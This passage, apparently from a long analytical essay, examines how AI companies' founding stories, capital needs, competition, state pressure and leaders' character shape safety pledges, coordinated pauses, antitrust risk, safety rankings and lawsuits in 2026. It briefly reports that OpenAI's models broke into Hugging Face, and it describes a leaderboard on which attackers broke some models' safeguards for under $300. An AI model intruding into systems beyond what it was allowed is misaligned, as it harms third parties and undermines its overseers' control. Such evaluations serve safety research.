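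Amodei would object that the example leaves out the Race to the Top. If the third company's influence cut the risk at the three careless companies from 20 percent to 19, the total would fall to 18.1 percent and joining would help. Other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for this effect.

Amodei denies that the Race to the Top is about finishing a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He adds in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This concession is important because if a company slightly behind the leader can still improve its rivals' behavior, it has to weigh the extra influence it would gain from being first against how much that would speed up the field.

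### Making a promise and dropping it

The same reasoning can support a safety promise one year and its removal a few years later. The first careful company in the example has a 25 percent chance of winning and lowers the risk by 2.5 points before accounting for haste. Suppose it promises to pause if its models become dangerous, and that the promise would reduce the chance of disaster after it wins from 10 percent to 8. While a pause is a distant prospect, the promise doesn't lower the company's chance of winning, so the benefit rises to 3 points (0.25 × 12).

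Then a model becomes dangerous, and the company's promise requires it to pause. If pausing would halve the company's chance of winning, keeping the promise is worth only 1.5 points (0.125 × 12), while dropping it is worth 2.5. The company therefore drops the promise and can truthfully say that its reasons have not changed.

Anthropic's pledge to pause, made in 2023 and removed in 2026, closely fits this pattern. OpenAI's directors could cite the stop-and-assist clause in its Charter to justify standing aside for a safer rival, or the Charter's line about the cutting edge to justify refusing.

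Outsiders value a safety promise because they expect the company to keep it even when it would rather not. A company can reasonably abandon a promise that would do more harm than good, but the people making that judgment have shares, colleagues and reputations that depend on the company continuing to compete. Even if they are sincere, a promise that depends on their judgment gives outsiders little assurance.

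### What researchers found in the companies' texts

Several researchers have studied how AI companies and their critics write about these premises. Barkett compared two essays published in the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how a writer's wording, framing and omissions support someone's authority, and found four rhetorical moves in both essays.

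| Move | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Disclaims the role of prophet, then makes prophecies | Amodei criticizes leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts a doubled human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalization | Presents the results of people's decisions as the next stage of history | Altman puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages |
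| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a risk and quickly sets it aside | Altman accepts that jobs will change but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" |
| Implicit indispensability | Describes a future that depends on companies like the writer's, without discussing their business | Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and neither writer mentions competitors or revenue |

Two of these moves can lead readers to accept parts of the frontier argument without arguing for them. Readers who accept that AI is the next stage of history have already accepted that somebody will build it, and if they can't picture the good future without these companies, they have also accepted that these companies should build it.

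Barkett thinks rivals would normally try to sound different, so the similarity suggests that the companies' position pushes their leaders toward this kind of writing. This explanation is plausible, but Barkett compares only two companies and concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. The similarity is also weaker than the list suggests. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman's essay, a sentence admitting that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", reads more like a qualified acknowledgment.

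Barkett also argues that such essays crowd out alternatives, so that a slower pace of development does not appear as an option. Two years later, both men publicly supported a slower pace, so the essays did not stop their own writers from changing course, whatever effect they had on readers.

De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. Two researchers developed codes for the content and language, and one of them applied the codes to every document. The team found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would face consequences for actual harm. The companies asked for regulation but wanted it limited. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended a cautious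 approach to legal liability.

De and colleagues read OpenAI's line about the cutting edge as a claim to authority, because it makes closeness to the technology a condition for guiding it. That seems right, but their reading of Google is harder to test. Google had written that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues think this strengthens Google's authority over all other uses, since it treats these as exceptions. But if resisting outside control and asking for it are both interpreted as claims to authority, no statement could be evidence against the theory.

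Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos from outside the companies, one each from MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute. They examined each text's vision of the future, social values, view of science and beliefs about how much people can still change. Despite their disagreements, all three present a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI's default future is extinction, Andreessen's is prosperity if governments don't interfere, and the institute's is deeper inequality.

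The first premise alone does not establish that safety requires building the most advanced AI. MIRI also believes that competition is driving companies toward superintelligence, but it concludes that governments should halt them, not that MIRI should build superintelligence itself.

None of these studies can show what a company does. Barkett studied how the essays try to persuade, not whether they succeed, and De and colleagues had no internal documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had written similar essays, gave the Pentagon different answers to the same demand. Private documents are better evidence of belief than public essays. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, then a potential partner, suggests that he argued privately for being the first to build AI before OpenAI made that argument publicly.

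### Whether a company can slow down alone

In June 2026 Anthropic applied the frontier argument to pausing. Felstead reports that, according to Anthropic, a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do next. A useful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

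Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Anthropic's description of itself does not quite fit. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, whereas a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of their pause. If Anthropic means this and its rivals feel the same way, the main obstacle is a lack of trust, which is still a difficult problem but one that reliable verification could solve.

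Senior people at rival companies, including Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, compared the expected surge in AI progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it, according to Axios.

The claim that no company can slow down alone is literally false. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 without an agreement that required their rivals to do the same. More accurately, no company can slow down for long without risking its place at the frontier. How much that risk matters depends on whether staying at the frontier is worthwhile for safety, which the frontier argument was supposed to establish.

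### The antitrust obstacle

An agreed slowdown would solve the competitive problem but might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these.

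Safety might not be a defense to an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

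The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk. Companies that sign separate contracts with a shared auditor have a better defense than companies that sign an agreement with one another. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

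Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them on September 18, 2026, before the companies had announced any joint pause. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to September 12, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement's acknowledgment of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They argue that slower progress would make their paid subscriptions less valuable.

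The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and endorsing an essay is much weaker than agreeing on a date or a limit. OpenAI's disclosure that it had spent weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google may help the plaintiffs, although companies can cooperate on safety research without agreeing to slow down.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements. The suit therefore allows a company to slow down alone, which Anthropic considers nearly useless, but threatens companies for moving toward the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic thinks would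 work.

Legislation would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own development, and control the overall pace. A company can support such a law without giving up the frontier argument, since the law would slow its American rivals too. In September, President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Later that month, his administration reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Amodei credits the accord with encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

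## Founding stories compared with other explanations

The frontier argument can justify keeping a safety promise or dropping it, so we often can't predict from a company's founding story which it will do. We might learn more from its need for capital, its rivals, government pressure or its leader's character. These explanations overlap with the founding story, but each predicts something that the story does not.

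| Explanation | What it predicts that the founding story does not | Case that fits | Case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for capital | Promises weaken when a company has to raise money, whatever its founders said | OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and ended its profit caps in 2025 | Google dropped its ban on weapons work when it had plenty of money |
| Competition | Companies with different stories loosen the same promises at about the same time | Several companies weakened their pledges to pause | OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training in 2026 |
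| State pressure | Conduct changes when a government's demands change | Google accepted the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic refused them |
| The leader's character | Companies with similar stories act differently under different leaders | Altman and Amodei gave the Pentagon different answers | Hassabis led DeepMind both when it won a ban on military use and after the ban had lapsed |

The founding story itself still has to pass the tests of cost and comparison.

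### Capital and legal form

Some founders tried to protect their missions from investors through unusual legal structures. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their practices to see whether structure affects what companies do. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but only Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque finds that all three ultimately settle conflicts in favor of their financial interest.

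Lévesque's explanation is that AI costs so much to train and run that these companies have to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock offerings to weaken the companies' missions further, though they also give activist shareholders new ways to object.

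OpenAI is the most useful case in this design because it changed its legal form twice while its stated mission stayed much the same. The comparison between companies is weaker, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in many ways besides their legal form. The finding also seems too strong, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms without knowing how much business it would lose. Lévesque could reply that the refusal was an investment in Anthropic's reputation, but if every sacrifice counts as an investment, no conduct could be evidence against the theory.

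Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) argues the opposite, that a company's structure may shape how it balances profit, safety and national security. The Pentagon dispute is a poor example, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both public benefit corporations when they gave different answers, while Google, an ordinary corporation, ended up closer to OpenAI.

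At Anthropic, at least, the need for capital is also partly a choice that follows from the company's founding story. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It needs much more because it has committed to buying enormous amounts of computing power to stay at the frontier, where it has to be according to its founding story.

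### Employees and suppliers who own shares

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls arrangements like OpenAI's earlier capped-profit structure "aligned structuring". They mostly restrain shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that shareholders may not be the main threat.

The chapter starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies lose their good intentions. Suppose a buyer offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. A small investor would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution. If the investor's shares have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the pollution prevented by refusing to sell is worth only 50 cents to the investor, who therefore sells. Other investors reason the same way.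 The directors expect this, so they adopt the polluting but profitable policy themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift".

Employees and suppliers at an AI company, by contrast, are few and hard to replace, so they can easily decide the outcome of a dispute by threatening to leave together. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave many of them shares, so these "superstakeholders" have a strong interest in profit and the power to insist on it. The chapter's main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft defeated a board that shareholders could not remove.

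The chapter also finds a weakness in Anthropic's trust. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue trustees for losing them money but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something dangerous and profitable. The trustees' one-year terms are also a problem. Research on foundation-owned companies suggests that they do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and people rarely come to feel that way in a year.

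Share ownership is a good explanation of what happened at OpenAI, but probably only a partial one. Employees also liked Altman, distrusted a board that would not explain itself, and believed they were defending the mission. The theory would be more convincing if employees with large holdings consistently opposed caution and those without shares supported it. Nobody has published such a comparison.

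### Competition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited their competitors. Meta is the most informative case because it began as a social network and never claimed to exist to make AI safe. Its founding story therefore can't explain why it retreated from its pledge, but competition easily could.

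Employees of these companies blame competition too. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces public comments from the letter's website by about 70 people who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to make all the companies "minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

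However, competition alone would not lead companies to hold back training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did that year. It is also a poor explanation for the two companies' joint statement on December 5. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news summary, reports that while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Although each company could have tried to claim the discovery first, they reported it to the US government, withheld their methods and announced it together. Their founding stories don't explain this very well either, since security researchers at ordinary companies often handle serious flaws similarly.

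### State pressure and the White House accord

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. Officials were worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Despite its reputation for caution, Anthropic was treated more harshly than OpenAI.

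The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29 put the same pressure on companies with very different founding stories. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) also reports the December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors.

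The accord probably requires the biggest changes from the companies whose founding stories had the least effect on their safety practices. Earlier that September, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By contrast, as of June, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had a meaningful safety team. If SpaceX has one by January, the accord will explain that better than anything Musk said about curiosity in 2023.

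The founding stories may still affect how each company carries out the accord. The government expects to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. A company that cares about the purpose of an audit might choose a more independent auditor, give it access to unreleased models and let it publish unfavorable findings, while another might do only what the standards require. Comparing the six companies on these choices would be fairly informative because they all made the same promise at the same time.

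Signing was voluntary, but the companies had already seen the government withdraw a product. Congress may go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Under such a law, a founding story would mainly affect what a company did beyond the legal minimum.

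The state doesn't always push companies toward caution. The administration demanded fewer limits on military use in February, then wanted safety auditors in September. A company that did whatever the government wanted would have agreed both times, as Google and OpenAI did. Anthropic agreed only to the auditors, so something besides state pressure influenced its decision.

### The character of the leader

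Amodei's character could explain his response to the Pentagon. He and Altman ran companies with similar missions, legal forms and public essays, yet they responded differently. Musk's career also fits an explanation based on character. He demanded control of OpenAI's planned for-profit in 2017 and later controlled both xAI and SpaceX, although OpenAI and xAI had different founding stories.

The influence of a founding story is hard to separate from that of a leader's character when a founder also leads the organization. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever all helped to found the companies or laboratories they later ran. The best test would be a change of leader. If Amodei left Anthropic and his successor kept refusing the same military work, the founding story or the people it had attracted would be a more likely cause than Amodei's convictions.

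In the Stanford study of Silicon Valley firms, founders' models of employment survived much better while a founder was still in charge, and AI developers may follow a similar pattern.

Hassabis's career shows the limits of explanations based on character. A leader's values matter less when the leader has less power to act on them, and Hassabis's influence over military contracts shrank after he sold DeepMind. He also changed his mind about binding guarantees.

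### Do safety rankings follow founding stories?

The AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, allows a wider comparison. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

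| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

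Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI all started with an argument about how to make advanced AI turn out well. Their scores average 1.90, compared with 0.77 for the other five companies. But xAI scored below Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so a founding story about safety isn't enough for a good score.

The index also partly rewards companies for their founding stories. Its indicators include a company's structure and mandate, whether it answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company that wrote its mission into an unusual legal structure can earn credit for it even if the structure doesn't affect how the company behaves.

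Leaving out the two areas that contain these indicators, governance and information sharing, makes the comparison fairer. The other four letter grades average about 2.25 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI and 1.83 for DeepMind. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to about 0.28, but the order stays the same.

Some of the changes in the ranking have nothing to do with founding stories. Between the December 2025 edition and the next, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither company's founding story changed in that time, but xAI stopped answering the survey. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so it is hard to tell from the ranking whether a company is careless or secretive.

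The grades for existential safety, which cover plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, are closest to the founders' original concern. No company got more than a D+. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which have the most to say about this danger, were the only ones that did not fail, but the reviewers still judged their plans to be poor. Some reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and the institute called for a pause in 2023, so the companies might dispute the standard. It is harder to argue that the grades reflect bias against one company, because every company's grade was low.

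Direct tests of models depend less on what companies say about themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, tests four models' safeguards under identical conditions. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300.

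Google DeepMind did much worse here than its founding story would suggest. State pressure could explain the result just as well as founding stories. That summer, the US government had restricted the release of the two models that did well, which gave Anthropic and OpenAI an unusually strong reason to strengthen those models' safeguards.

On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The ranking is useful for choosing a product, but a company could score well on it and still train its next model recklessly.

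### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

If a founding story works mainly through recruitment, employees of a company that stresses danger should be more willing to support a way to slow down. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes staff numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn that day, which give a rough signing rate for three of the companies.

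| Employer | Signatories on the first day | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No comparable figure | Unknown |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Errors in the LinkedIn figures are unlikely to explain the difference, because Anthropic would have needed almost 17,000 employees to match OpenAI's rate. Google's rate is much less certain. The 191 signatories could work anywhere at Google, so dividing them by DeepMind's staff makes the rate too high. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) puts the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000. Dividing by that figure gives a rate of about 0.1 percent, which is probably too low because most of those people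 don't work on AI.

Several other things could have raised Anthropic's rate:

- Amodei and several co-founders signed, so Anthropic's employees were agreeing with their boss. Altman was not among the leading signatories, although Axios reports him saying that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.
- A larger share of Anthropic's staff may do research, and researchers may be more likely to sign. Anthropic's signatories did include recruiters and sales staff.
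- Colleagues persuade one another. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organize the letter, according to The Decoder, and they may have had better contacts at some companies than at others.
- OpenAI had admitted a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This may have made some of its employees keener to sign and others more reluctant to draw attention to the company.

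The numbers also don't show whether people join Anthropic because they worry about AI or start to worry after working there. The first would be recruitment and the second persuasion, but either would support the idea that a founding story shapes a company's staff.

Signing was also fairly easy, because the letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories "don't want a pause". A more demanding statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six signatories among Anthropic's current staff, five at Google DeepMind and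 four at OpenAI, with no corporate leaders from any of them. Anthropic's large lead on the letter was almost absent on this statement. Opinion may have changed in the nine months between the statement and the letter, but Anthropic's employees seem to have stood out much more when the request did not threaten their employer's plans.

The subject of a letter also affects how many employees sign it. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon's demands. Engadget reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About twice as many Google employees signed that letter as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. Google's staff had been fighting over military work since Project Maven in 2018, so a company's later history may shape its employees' concerns as much as its founding does.

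The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that employees with valuable shares would resist a slowdown. Shortly before a stock offering that would make many of them rich, nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff publicly supported preparing for a slowdown. This is only weak evidence against the chapter's argument, because preparing for a slowdown would not have reduced the value of anyone's shares much.

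Some signatories are no longer there to object, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI and Sofia Liguori of Google DeepMind.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

There are too few companies to separate these explanations statistically. If the founding story and the four alternatives were each rated either strong or weak, there would be 32 possible combinations (2⁵). Five companies can cover at most five of those combinations, and the companies are not independent of one another.

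The available documents also differ by company. Musk's lawsuit made public OpenAI's private emails and a journal entry by its president, while most of what we know about Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence comes from what they chose to publish. Comparing OpenAI's private doubts with Anthropic's public principles would make Anthropic look better than it might deserve.

Studying only the leading companies introduces survivorship bias as well, because it excludes any laboratory that kept an expensive promise, ran out of money and closed. Founding stories may therefore seem less influential than they are, since the companies that followed theirs most faithfully may be missing from the sample.

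Nobody can run a controlled experiment that gives similar companies different founding stories. The closest substitute is comparing how companies responded to the same pressures, such as the Pentagon's demand, the summer's security incidents and the White House accord. These all happened in one country within a year, and some affected how the companies responded to the others.

### How mission language can gain outside force

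A founding story can also start to constrain a company when outsiders use it as evidence. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reports that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

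The FTC can act against deceptive practices. Broadly, a company deceives consumers if it says or leaves out something likely to mislead a reasonable customer about a matter that affects their choices. A promise to benefit humanity is probably too vague to meet this test, since few people choose a chatbot because of it and it is hard to prove false. A claim that a company tests its models in isolation is much more specific, and investigators can compare it with how the company tested them. The FTC is therefore more likely to enforce the detailed assurances companies give in support of their missions than the missions themselves.

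Lévesque lists securities law as one way to hold AI companies to their word. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it misled them about its safety practices and the share price fell when the truth came out. Such a suit would compensate investors for their losses but wouldn't compensate the public for the danger.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 under California's laws on unfair business practices. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, rather than the companies' promises.

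Plaintiffs can quote the warning in a company's founding story to help show that the company knew about the danger, and still dispute the story's conclusion that the company should build AI itself. The company can reply that a warning that something might happen does not prove that it is likely, or that the company's own products would cause it.

The plaintiffs also face a more ordinary obstacle. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and no one has yet lost either to a future catastrophe. The state's own lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in avoids this problem because the attorney general can sue without having lost money.

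If courts accept leaders' warnings as evidence against them, companies will have a reason to stop giving warnings. A founder who worries about AI might, on a lawyer's advice, write only about benefits such as cures and productivity. Employees and regulators would then have fewer public statements to hold the company to. Courts could reduce this problem by giving more weight to specific assurances that turned out to be false than to honest statements about risk.
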